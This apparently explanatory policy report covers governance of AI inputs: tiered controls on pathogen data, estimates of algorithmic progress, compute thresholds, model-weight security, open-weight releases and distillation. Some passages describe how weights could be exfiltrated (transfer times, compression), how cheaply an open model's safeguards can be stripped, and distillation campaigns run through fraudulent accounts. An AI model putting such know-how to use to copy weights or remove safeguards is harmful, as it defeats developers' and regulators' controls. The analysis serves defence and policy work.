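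The framework sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, or BDLs, by how much each type would probably help a model acquire dangerous abilities:

| Level | What the data could teach a model | What a user would need |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below | Nothing |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs of use and limits on bulk downloads |
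| BDL-2 | Traits of animal viruses with pandemic potential, such as the ability to jump between species | Verified identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval for the particular use, in a secure facility |
| BDL-4 | What makes a variant more dangerous than its natural form | Screening in advance and the closest monitoring, in a secure facility |

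The names imitate the biosafety levels of laboratories, but the two scales do not correspond.

Bloomfield and colleagues would have Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write rules specific enough to apply without much judgement, naming virus families, traits and quantities of data. A dataset would then go through these steps:

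1. The lead researcher classifies the planned data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool from the board.
2. An institutional or regional committee reviews the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The board handles the more worrying kinds of experiment itself.
3. A researcher who disagrees can appeal to an independent body.

The rules would apply to private laboratories as well as public ones. Much American research oversight binds only institutions that take government money. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which has run much of that oversight, is also the world's largest funder of basic research. Bloomfield and colleagues think a funder is too close to the scientists to judge these risks, though they would accept NIH rules as a stopgap if Congress were slow to act.

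At the top two levels, researchers would work in a *trusted research environment*. They send their code to the data, and only results that have passed a check leave the facility. OpenSAFELY already runs health research in England this way. For the most hazardous data, the weights of any model trained in the facility would also have to stay there. However, existing facilities have not hosted large AI training runs, so new ones would need their own secure clusters or a partnership with a large cloud company. Some other technical safeguards are immature. For example, hidden watermarks could help trace a leaked dataset but may not survive editing.

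All existing data and most new data would stay open. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* estimates that the controls would cover only 1 percent of biological data, but that figure seems to refer to the functional data in the upper tiers. As written, BDL-1 would also cover new genome sequences from any virus that infects animals or plants, and disease surveillance routinely produces such sequences. BDL-1's restrictions are light, but they would affect many more people than the estimate suggests.

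### Existing limits on biological data

Scientists already accept limits on access to human genetic data, mainly to protect privacy. The NIH requires the researchers it funds to protect individuals' data, and committees of its employees decide who may see it. Bloomfield and colleagues report that these committees can take months, that some decisions look arbitrary or aimed at disfavoured research, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. Their proposal guarantees deadlines and appeals to address these problems.

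The US Justice Department uses a blunter method. Since 8 April 2025, the rule set out in its *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) has prohibited or restricted transactions that give certain countries, or people and companies tied to them, access to Americans' personal data in bulk. CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* lists the countries as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. The Department of Justice's *Title 28* text defines "bulk" as genomic data on more than 100 Americans, or certain other biological data on more than 1,000, counted over twelve months so that a seller cannot avoid the limit by splitting up a sale.

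The Department of Justice's *Data Security* page calls these measures "effectively export controls" and lists the development of AI and military capabilities among the uses the department wants to prevent. But the rule depends on who receives the data and how many people it describes, whereas the BDLs depend on what a model could learn from it. The rule would stop a Chinese company from buying 200 Americans' genomes, but it would not cover a dataset on a dangerous virus unless that dataset also contained Americans' personal data. According to PolicyRisk, the rule exempts published material, so it too has little effect once data is public.

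These precedents show that a government can restrict valuable biological data without closing down the research that uses it. They are weaker evidence that restrictions hold back AI, because the NIH never set out to do that and the Justice Department's rule is recent.

### Objections and replies

Much of the relevant data is already public, so Bloomfield and colleagues propose to govern only new data. They assume that functional data matters most, reasoning that cells and whole organisms are too complex and noisy for a model to predict a trait such as transmissibility from genes alone. The proposal depends on this assumption, but they concede that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts doubt that excluding pathogen data does much to limit dangerous abilities, because design methods often draw on unrelated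 or widely available data.

Results from Evo 2 support both sides of this dispute. The model did badly on the viruses that its developers left out of its training data, which shows that training data shapes ability. But it learned to predict the effects of mutations in other organisms from DNA sequences alone, without laboratory measurements. If that holds for viruses too, restricting functional data will achieve less than assumed in the tiers. Bloomfield and colleagues say they would then have to revise the framework, and they call for experiments that add or remove particular datasets and measure the effect. These experiments should be done before any law fixes the tiers.

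Restrictions could also slow defences against disease. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told The Irish Times (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026) that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or vaccine. The World Health Organization considers the sharing of pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. Bloomfield and colleagues reply that approved researchers would keep their access, and that governments should lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak.

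The outbreak exception might come too late. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by an academic at the University of Virginia who otherwise supports the proposal, applies it to early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January, and Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Under the BDLs, many laboratory studies from those weeks might have fallen into the top two tiers, and an expert panel would have had to decide whether to release them before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. One remedy would be to reverse the default, so that data on a virus newly found in patients stays open until the board restricts it. This would leave some dangerous data unprotected, but a delay in vaccine work during a pandemic could do far more harm.

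According to the *Science* paper, governments must not let biosecurity concerns exclude researchers from poorer countries, but it is unclear how they would prevent this. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared secure platform, with user fees covering its running costs. That would help small American laboratories, but a laboratory elsewhere might have to ask a foreign authority for permission, possibly to use data from its own region. Scientists also have career reasons to resist restrictions. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) notes that university promotion committees reward openly published code and models, and that most would not value a restricted release in the same way.

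Finally, data restricted in one country can appear openly in another. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their framework will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. They are optimistic because no country benefits when dangerous AI abilities spread. That gives governments a good reason to keep such data from terrorists, but a government may still want the abilities for itself. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders cannot easily judge what a model could learn from data that a state does not share. Data controls would therefore mainly deny a hostile state new American data, while the state's own laboratories could keep producing more.

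The United States also has reasons to collect more biological data. In *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology calls such data especially important for realising AI's potential, and the White House's Genesis Mission aims to train AI on large scientific datasets. Collecting more data need not conflict with the BDLs. A secure facility with well-organised data would be useful to approved researchers, and Bloomfield and colleagues expect common standards to improve the data itself. But an agency rewarded for building large datasets may be slow to classify them as dangerous.

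### Data controls compared with a compute limit

Scaling down Sastry and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4 gives the rough cost of a training run at the 2023 executive order's threshold for biological models:

10²³ ÷ (2 × 10²⁵) × $100 million = $500,000

On the same assumptions, the run would occupy about 130 H100 chips for a month. Evo 2's predecessor, Evo 1, took only 1.26 × 10²² FLOP, which would cost about $63,000 and occupy 16 chips for a month. Many companies and universities could afford that, and a regulator would struggle to find such a run among the other uses of rented chips.

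The compute threshold also fails to pick out the more dangerous models. Evo 2 took 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, more than 20 times the threshold, but its developers had removed the most worrying data from its training set. A smaller model trained on the right functional data could be more dangerous and stay below the threshold. Epoch AI found that the top protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as specialised protein models, so the specialised models are the most likely to fall below the threshold. It also found that the compute used to train biological sequence models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over six years, a rate at which ordinary research would soon pass any fixed threshold.

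The threshold placed little burden on developers because it only required reporting. A ban at the same level would have stopped Evo 2, including its work on human disease genes, and a ban low enough to include Evo 1 would have covered much of the field. The BDLs would not affect most of those developers. They would burden virologists and public health agencies, who would have to classify data, wait for committees and work in secure facilities funded by taxpayers. The burden could be heavy for the people affected, but there are far fewer of them.

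An authority also had to know what a developer was training on to tell whether the lower compute threshold applied. Even so, a compute rule can cover models trained on data that is already public, which the BDLs do not restrict. For those models, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes matching checks on users to the risk of each tool, which avoids having to guess a model's abilities from the size of its training run.

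## Algorithms and research knowledge as a target

Keeping an algorithm secret achieves less than keeping new laboratory measurements secret. Other researchers have to repeat the experiments to get the measurements, but they can come up with the same algorithm themselves and often test it cheaply. Algorithms still matter a great deal for compute governance, because the faster they improve, the sooner a limit on chips stops working.

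### Papers, recipes and skill

Published methods are the easiest kind of algorithmic knowledge to copy. Google researchers described the Transformer in a 2017 paper, and any competent programmer could then build one.

Companies also have unpublished training recipes, which set out the mix of training text, the settings for each stage and the tasks for reinforcement learning. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, its training compute and the makeup of its data. A thief could copy a recipe as easily as any other file.

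Other knowledge is tacit, such as the ability to tell why a large run is going wrong. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Engineers learn to tell which ideas will work at large scale by working on large clusters, so this skill spreads mainly when people work together or change employers.

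### The attempt to restrict RSA

In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised the RSA cipher at MIT. Anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a second, private key can read it. *Scientific American* described the cipher that August and invited readers to write to MIT for the paper. A few weeks earlier, an employee of the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had warned an engineering society that publishing such research might violate arms export rules. The agency said he had acted on his own. MIT held back copies of the paper while it took legal advice, then mailed them, and a journal published the method in early 1978.

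Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had already found an equivalent cipher in 1973. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, but this did not stop the MIT group from finding it independently in 1977.

The United States had more success restricting products than ideas. Through much of the 1990s it limited exports of strong encryption software, so companies sold web browsers abroad with weakened encryption. Supporters of the encryption program PGP got around the limits by printing its source code in books, which the rules did not cover, and scanning them overseas.

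RSA is an imperfect precedent for controlling AI algorithms, because the cipher fits on a page and runs on an ordinary computer. A better way to train a language model, by contrast, is of little use to someone without chips and data. Publishing it therefore helps well-equipped rivals much more than a small group.

### How fast algorithms improve

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a level of capability, list each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and draw a line through them. The alternative is a statistical model that separates the effect of better algorithms from that of larger training runs.

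The standard estimate, that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others on pre-training in language models from 2012 to 2023. Ho also wrote an Epoch AI post that gives a confidence interval of 1.5 to 64. He concedes that the paper wrongly assumed all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time, which could have made the estimate much too high or too low.

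In December 2025 Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C. They related it to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the capability gained from a given proportional increase in compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same score falls by this factor:

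g = e^(Δb / k)

The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within a family, which share the same algorithms and data. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so g = e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The result is very sensitive to k, which the group estimated from only twelve models. The first two Llama generations imply gains of about 5-fold and 4-fold a year, and the third implies 20-fold. The intervals around those figures run from 1, which means no progress, to 50.

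*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives much higher figures. The institute favours the option of international limits on AI development. Scher drew trend lines through the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025 at several levels of capability. The median gain was 16-fold a year, and the average, using weights he chose, was about 60-fold. Results for individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold. After considering other evidence, Scher thought 20-fold was most likely, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

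Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, replied that results so widely spread showed the method was unreliable. He also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, explained most of the result. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16 and an average of 44, and Shah withdrew that objection. His other objections are harder to answer. Developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more inference. Their forecasts were still close. Scher expected that within a year a developer could match a certain DeepSeek model with a twentieth of its compute, and Shah expected about a thirteenth.

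Much of the gap between 6 and 60 arises because the two estimates cover different things. Scher measures *catch-up*, the training compute needed to match an ability that someone else has already demonstrated. A follower knows the ability is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. Ho and colleagues looked at models at the frontier of capability. They left out distilled models because distillation draws on compute from outside a model's final training run, which could distort the link between training compute and capability. Catch-up matters more to a government that wants to keep a rival from gaining an ability that already exists.

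Neither figure measures algorithms alone. In his Epoch AI post, Ho estimates overall progress at about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. At that rate, the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would bring a millionfold gain, although the two models' designs aren't that different. He suggests that much of the gain came from better data, including text generated by other models. Restricting research on algorithms would do little to slow the gains from data.

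### Why the scale of training matters

Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues replaced the newer components of a small Transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced compute needs by less than a factor of 10, and others from the literature would add less than another factor of 10. The 2024 paper had estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

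Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains they could account for to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. At the scale of 2017's training runs, the gap was about 77 times. The other change was the Chinchilla project's method of dividing a compute budget.

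Their largest models had only about 29 million weights, so their figures for large runs extrapolate far beyond what they tested. A simpler comparison also suggests slow progress at small scale. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They summarise Gundlach and colleagues' findings as pre-training gains of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

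### How much time a compute cut buys

Suppose a capability takes F FLOP to reach today. After t years of progress at rate g, it takes F / gᵗ. If a government cuts a developer's compute by a factor of k, the developer can afford only F / k. It reaches the capability when gᵗ = k, so the delay is:

t = ln k / ln g

| Yearly gain (g) | Where the estimate comes from | Delay from a tenfold cut | Delay from a hundredfold cut |
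|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Small-scale pre-training, from Gundlach and colleagues | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 3 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 | MIRI's median for catch-up | 0.83 years | 1.7 years |
| 60 | MIRI's weighted average for catch-up | 0.56 years | 1.1 years |

Because of the logarithm, a hundredfold cut buys only twice as much time as a tenfold cut. The formula makes several assumptions:

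- The restricted developer gets new algorithms as soon as anyone else. If the best ones stay secret, the delay is longer.
- Its compute stays at the reduced level. If its compute grows c-fold a year, the delay falls to ln k / ln(g × c). Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year since 2010. With fourfold growth and g = 3, a tenfold cut buys only 11 months.
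- Progress is equally fast at every scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a developer confined to small runs waits longer than the standard estimates imply.
- The cut doesn't slow algorithmic progress itself. That is reasonable for export controls on one country, since research continues elsewhere, but less so for a worldwide cap.
- The developer can't make up the difference with more inference.

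The formula gives the delay in reaching a fixed capability, not the time needed to catch up with the leaders, who will probably have advanced further by then.

By the same arithmetic, a fixed threshold quickly goes out of date. If a danger began at 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, when the EU adopted its threshold, two years later it would begin at about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP at g = 3, or 2.8 × 10²³ at g = 6. To keep catching that danger, a regulator would have to lower the threshold every year, which would bring more and more developers under the rule.

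### Do researchers need large amounts of compute?

Limits on compute would delay AI progress for longer if they also slowed the invention of better algorithms. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) investigated whether they would by listing 36 pre-training innovations used in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the compute used for experiments in the paper that introduced it and noted how powerful the hardware was.

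Some important ideas took little compute to develop. The experiments in the Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which eight H100 chips could do in about five hours at 30 percent utilisation. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of FLOP, usually because they made the same calculation more efficient, so researchers could test them without training a whole model. But some of these nine still required many chips. ZeRO, a technique for spreading training across processors, needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

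Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year and hardware capacity about 2.1-fold. Computing power per dollar grew only 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips alone don't explain the growth.

Barnett asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under strict compute limits. About half used no more compute than training GPT-2 did, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress much, and that export controls probably won't slow it in rival countries. If the trends continue, though, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, and caps at that level might slow research. Developers used 10 to 100 times more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train frontier models in 2025.

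The catalogue probably understates how much compute research uses. It leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, post-training and the unpublished work of closed laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and that most of the rest went to experiments. However, researchers with fewer chips would run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones earlier.

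Unlike Barnett, a University of Chicago team found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Validation may explain much of the difference between the two conclusions. Inventing the Transformer took little compute, but its advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, and finding out how far it would grow required a large cluster.

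If developers need large amounts of compute to validate new algorithms, compute limits would hinder the leading developers most, because nobody else has done that validation for them. Followers can read which methods worked in the technical reports on models such as Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. An export control would then barely slow the restricted country's access to new algorithms, whereas a worldwide cap could slow everyone's. The evidence is thin, however. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips was inconclusive.

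### Secrecy, law and publication norms

Companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, at no cost to the state. But secrecy doesn't last long. OpenAI did not publish its method for training o1, its first reasoning model, and DeepSeek came close to matching the model within months. Ho attributes this to fast progress and possibly a lot of distillation. Secrecy also hides methods from regulators and outside safety researchers, and it doesn't slow the company that developed them.

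Trade-secret law lets a company sue someone who steals its recipes. It doesn't prohibit independent discovery, which is how the MIT group arrived at GCHQ's cipher, and it doesn't stop a company from publishing a dangerous method of its own. A company that loses a recipe to a laboratory in an unfriendly country may never get the case before a court.

Export rules can restrict a company that wants to share its methods. US rules can treat showing controlled technical information to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. But they generally exempt published information and basic research intended for publication, so a company can usually free a method from the rules by publishing it. The rules therefore suit methods that companies already want to keep secret.

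Requiring a licence before publication would close that gap, but in the United States it would face a constitutional challenge. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued over a rule that required him to get a licence to publish encryption code. An appeals court ruled for him in 1999, then withdrew its ruling so that it could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the court decided.

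Researchers can also agree not to publish. American physicists did this with nuclear fission in 1940, before there was a bomb project to protect. The lack of papers alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who wrote to Stalin in 1942 to urge work on a bomb. AI researchers would find such an agreement harder to keep because they work in many competing companies and countries, their careers depend on publication, and a firm that is behind can gain customers and recruits by publishing what the leaders keep secret.

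It is also hard to decide which algorithmic research to withhold. A paper on a dangerous virus can be identified by its subject, but a more efficient way to train language models lowers the cost of a translation tool about as much as that of a hacking tool. The best candidates for withholding are narrower methods, such as those for spreading a training run across many small sites, which would directly weaken the monitoring of large data centres.

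In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well as compute. Inspectors could keep track of the relatively few people able to advance the frontier and interview them regularly. He acknowledges that researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and that states might refuse access to classified programmes. Restrictions this broad would also delay useful work and limit scientists' freedom to choose their subjects. They are hard to justify unless a government believes that the danger is severe and close.

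Measuring algorithmic progress would be less intrusive than limiting it. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI assistants. A regulator could use these figures to decide when to lower a compute threshold, without learning any company's training methods.

### When AI systems do the research

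AI systems already write much of the code in AI laboratories, and better systems might speed up the research that produces their successors. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this process would accelerate without more people or chips. Three numbers, multiplied together, would have to exceed 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They put the first number at about 1 and the last at about 6.5, measuring capability with an index from Epoch AI. For the product to exceed 1, the middle number must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate the actual effect at 9 percent, which gives a product of about 0.6. That is too low for a self-sustaining acceleration, although they think the effect has been growing. The estimate rests partly on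 engineers' reports of their own productivity, and companies have published almost nothing about how much compute they use for AI research assistants.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if automated AI research sets off a self-reinforcing loop of software improvement, limits on hardware would stop mattering, because software alone could make AI far more powerful very quickly. Ho thinks this is less likely than he used to, because past gains depended on ever larger training runs, but he still gives about a 15 percent chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year. At that rate, a tenfold cut in compute would delay progress by about ten weeks.

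Automated research would also change which controls work. Inspectors would learn little from interviewing scientists if most of the work happened inside a data centre, and an AI system that can do research isn't tied to one place by a career or country, as a scientist may be. But automated researchers need chips, so controls on compute would limit algorithmic research more easily. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. A government that could see how large data centres use their chips might notice a surge in automated research.

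Controlling compute can limit automated research only while that research takes many chips. Barnett points out that AI able to automate research could drive progress through inference alone, which needs only a few chips per copy. A few copies would work slowly and would still need chips for experiments. But if the developer published the weights or a thief copied them, anyone with a small cluster could start automating research, and limits would have to reach every place where the model might run.

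## Trained models: weights and outputs as a target

A developer's chips, data, research and staff all contribute to one file of weights. Anyone who copies it gets the finished model without paying for those inputs. This makes weights a more valuable target than any single input, but controls on them have to work the first time, because nobody can reliably get a copy back. Others can also get part of the benefit without the weights through distillation, which means training another model on the first model's outputs.

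### Why nobody can take weights back

Barnett puts the weights of the leading open-weight models at about 1 terabyte, a sixtieth of the size of the Apertus training text. The 10-gigabit connection that could carry that text in 13 hours could carry these weights in about 13 minutes:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

Running the model takes only a few chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold a terabyte of weights. Two standard eight-chip machines would hold the weights and leave some memory for the calculations, and a regulator watching for large data centres would not notice them.

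Many copies of a model's weights exist even before any theft, because the developer runs many instances on different chips during training and regularly saves snapshots. If a government ordered the developer to delete the model, inspectors could watch it wipe its disks, but they could not show that no copy remained elsewhere. Tamper-proof logs of the training run would not prove this either, because someone could still read weights off a chip through physical side effects such as its power use. This would be easiest for the developer, which has the hardware. Constant surveillance afterwards could not rule out an earlier theft. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and concludes that governments should restrain the training of dangerous models, because containing one would require monitoring even small clusters.

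A domestic regulator can tolerate some doubt about whether a company has deleted a banned model, since a company that secretly kept a copy could not sell it openly and would risk prosecution if an employee talked. Rival states have no such reassurance, because a secret copy in a military data centre would be useful even without customers.

### Guarding closed weights

A developer that keeps its weights secret sells access to the model through a website or an API, which lets other software send requests and receive answers. The developer can then refuse a customer, record what people ask, or withdraw the model, as long as nobody steals the weights.

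RAND's five levels of security for model weights correspond to the attackers that each should usually stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professionals who attack opportunistically.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. Leading state hacking agencies in their standard operations.
5. The same agencies when the weights are a top priority.

No company met the third of RAND's security levels in 2024. Anthropic announced stronger protections in May 2025, but designed them mainly against attackers without a state's resources. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels to state its security targets. Outsiders mostly have to take such statements on trust, partly because a full description of the defences would help attackers.

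Weight files are large, so one defence against theft is to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, as Anthropic does. At 1 megabit per second, a terabyte would take about 93 days to copy out, which gives the security team time to notice. Storing each weight less precisely makes the file smaller, and at a quarter of the size the transfer would take about 23 days. Barnett cites a 2026 paper arguing that aggressive compression makes theft feasible.

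Weight security is an unusual target for governance because the companies want it too. A stolen model costs its developer sales. But the developer doesn't bear the harm a thief might do to other people with the model, so it will probably spend less on security than the public would want. That is a good reason for a legal standard such as the EU's duty to protect models with systemic risk. The highest level of security would be expensive, though, and would slow down the researchers who need to use the weights every day.

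### Publishing the weights

Many developers release their models' weights publicly. Sharing them with a limited group is a possible compromise, but the weights can leak. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop weights spreading beyond a small group but could hardly verify that they had succeeded.

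Companies want open-weight models because they can run them on their own machines, keep customers' data there, and adapt the models to their work. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot AI. Published weights also let researchers outside the large companies study how a model works and how its safeguards fail.

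The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, compares Chinese open-weight models with the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress later spent $5 billion to remove from American networks. Models are harder to trace than that equipment because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without telling customers where it came from.

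The comparison works less well for dependence, the committee's other worry. Neither Beijing nor Washington can recall published weights, so an American company could keep running a model it had already downloaded. It might face a licence dispute, since some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and it might not get the next version. That is much less leverage than a supplier has over customers whose equipment needs its parts and repairs.

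The committee reports that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. An American developer judged it about as capable at this as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If so, withholding Mythos Preview delayed the public release of that ability by about five months. That developer competes with Zhipu, but the US standards agency NIST also called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. The committee estimates that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in compute.

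A government has most influence just before a model's weights are released. It could require developers to test the model on the assumption that users will remove its safeguards, or to offer it through an API for some months before publishing the weights. The delay would give defenders time to fix security flaws the model can find, but it would bind only developers the government can regulate. If a foreign developer has already published an equally capable model, delaying a domestic one protects very little and drives users to the foreign one. The committee wants an American alternative to the Chinese models, but a capable one could not be recalled either.

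The committee recommends keeping Chinese models out of federal systems and critical infrastructure, which is much easier to enforce because agencies and their contractors follow procurement rules. This would protect those systems from hidden flaws in the models, but it would not stop criminals from using the same weights to attack those systems.

### How distillation works

Distillation began as a way to shrink a developer's own models. In a 2015 paper, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google trained small networks on a large network's predictions as well as on correct answers. The correct answer for a photograph might be just "wolf", while a large model might give a 90 percent probability to "wolf", 9 percent to "dog" and almost nothing to "teapot". The small model then also learns that wolves look more like dogs than teapots.

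Companies that sell language models usually return text instead of full probabilities, so a developer distilling someone else's model does roughly the following:

1. It writes many prompts covering a skill it wants its own model to have.
2. It sends them to the stronger model and stores the answers, preferably with the reasoning worked out.
3. It trains its own model to give similar answers, just as it would with examples written by people.

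The stronger model can also score the weaker model's attempts, and the weaker model learns by reinforcement learning to score higher.

In either case the chips that produce the answers belong to the stronger model's owner. A developer that can't buy those chips therefore gets some of their benefit by paying to use the model. FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which supports legislation on the subject, calls this a loophole in the chip export controls.

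### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House's China committee accusing DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on the abilities of American models. OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately about a year earlier, soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models:

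| Company | Exchanges | Skills it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other models' answers, avoiding censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use and coordination of tools |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. Anthropic says it is highly confident about who was responsible. Its evidence is mainly its own customer records, which outsiders can't easily check, though it says other companies saw some of the same actors on their platforms. It also reports that MiniMax, during its campaign, moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of the model's release. If that is right, MiniMax valued the answers highly.

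The US government then took up the accusations. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot, over Kimi K3, of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). In September three American security agencies issued a joint advisory about distillation by six Chinese companies.

China rejects the claims. It also threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used the claims as a pretext to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

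### How much distillation can explain

Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories' recent advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Just Security argues that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. Fedasiuk accepts that distillation helps Chinese companies get a model started on reasoning, but he credits the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in its reinforcement learning. He also says Moonshot developed its method for coordinating many AI agents itself. He expects stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

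Nobody seems to have measured distillation's share, but the numbers in Anthropic's account allow a rough check. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, then:

16.5 million exchanges × 2,000 tokens = 33 billion tokens

That is about 0.2 percent of the text that Apertus trained on, so the answers could not have replaced pre-training, but they could have helped a great deal in post-training. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that about 800,000 examples from R1 were enough to pass much of its reasoning ability to smaller existing models. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were about sixteen times that number, and DeepSeek's 150,000 were less than a fifth of it.

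Distillation can therefore plausibly explain how a company with a good base model quickly became better at coding or using tools. It does not explain how the company got the base model, which took large amounts of text, engineering and compute. According to ASIS International, Kratsios wrote in an April White House memo that distilled products can appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks. If the match is only apparent, distillation explains more of the Chinese models' test scores than of their usefulness.

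Anthropic also argues that distilling at scale takes advanced chips, so export controls limit it. But training on the stronger model's answers needs fairly few chips. For a model with a trillion weights, one pass through 33 billion tokens would take at most about 2 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, which 1,000 H100s at 30 percent utilisation could do in about eight days. Reinforcement learning using the stronger model's scores would take more compute. The controls matter much more for the base model, without which the stronger model's answers are of little use.

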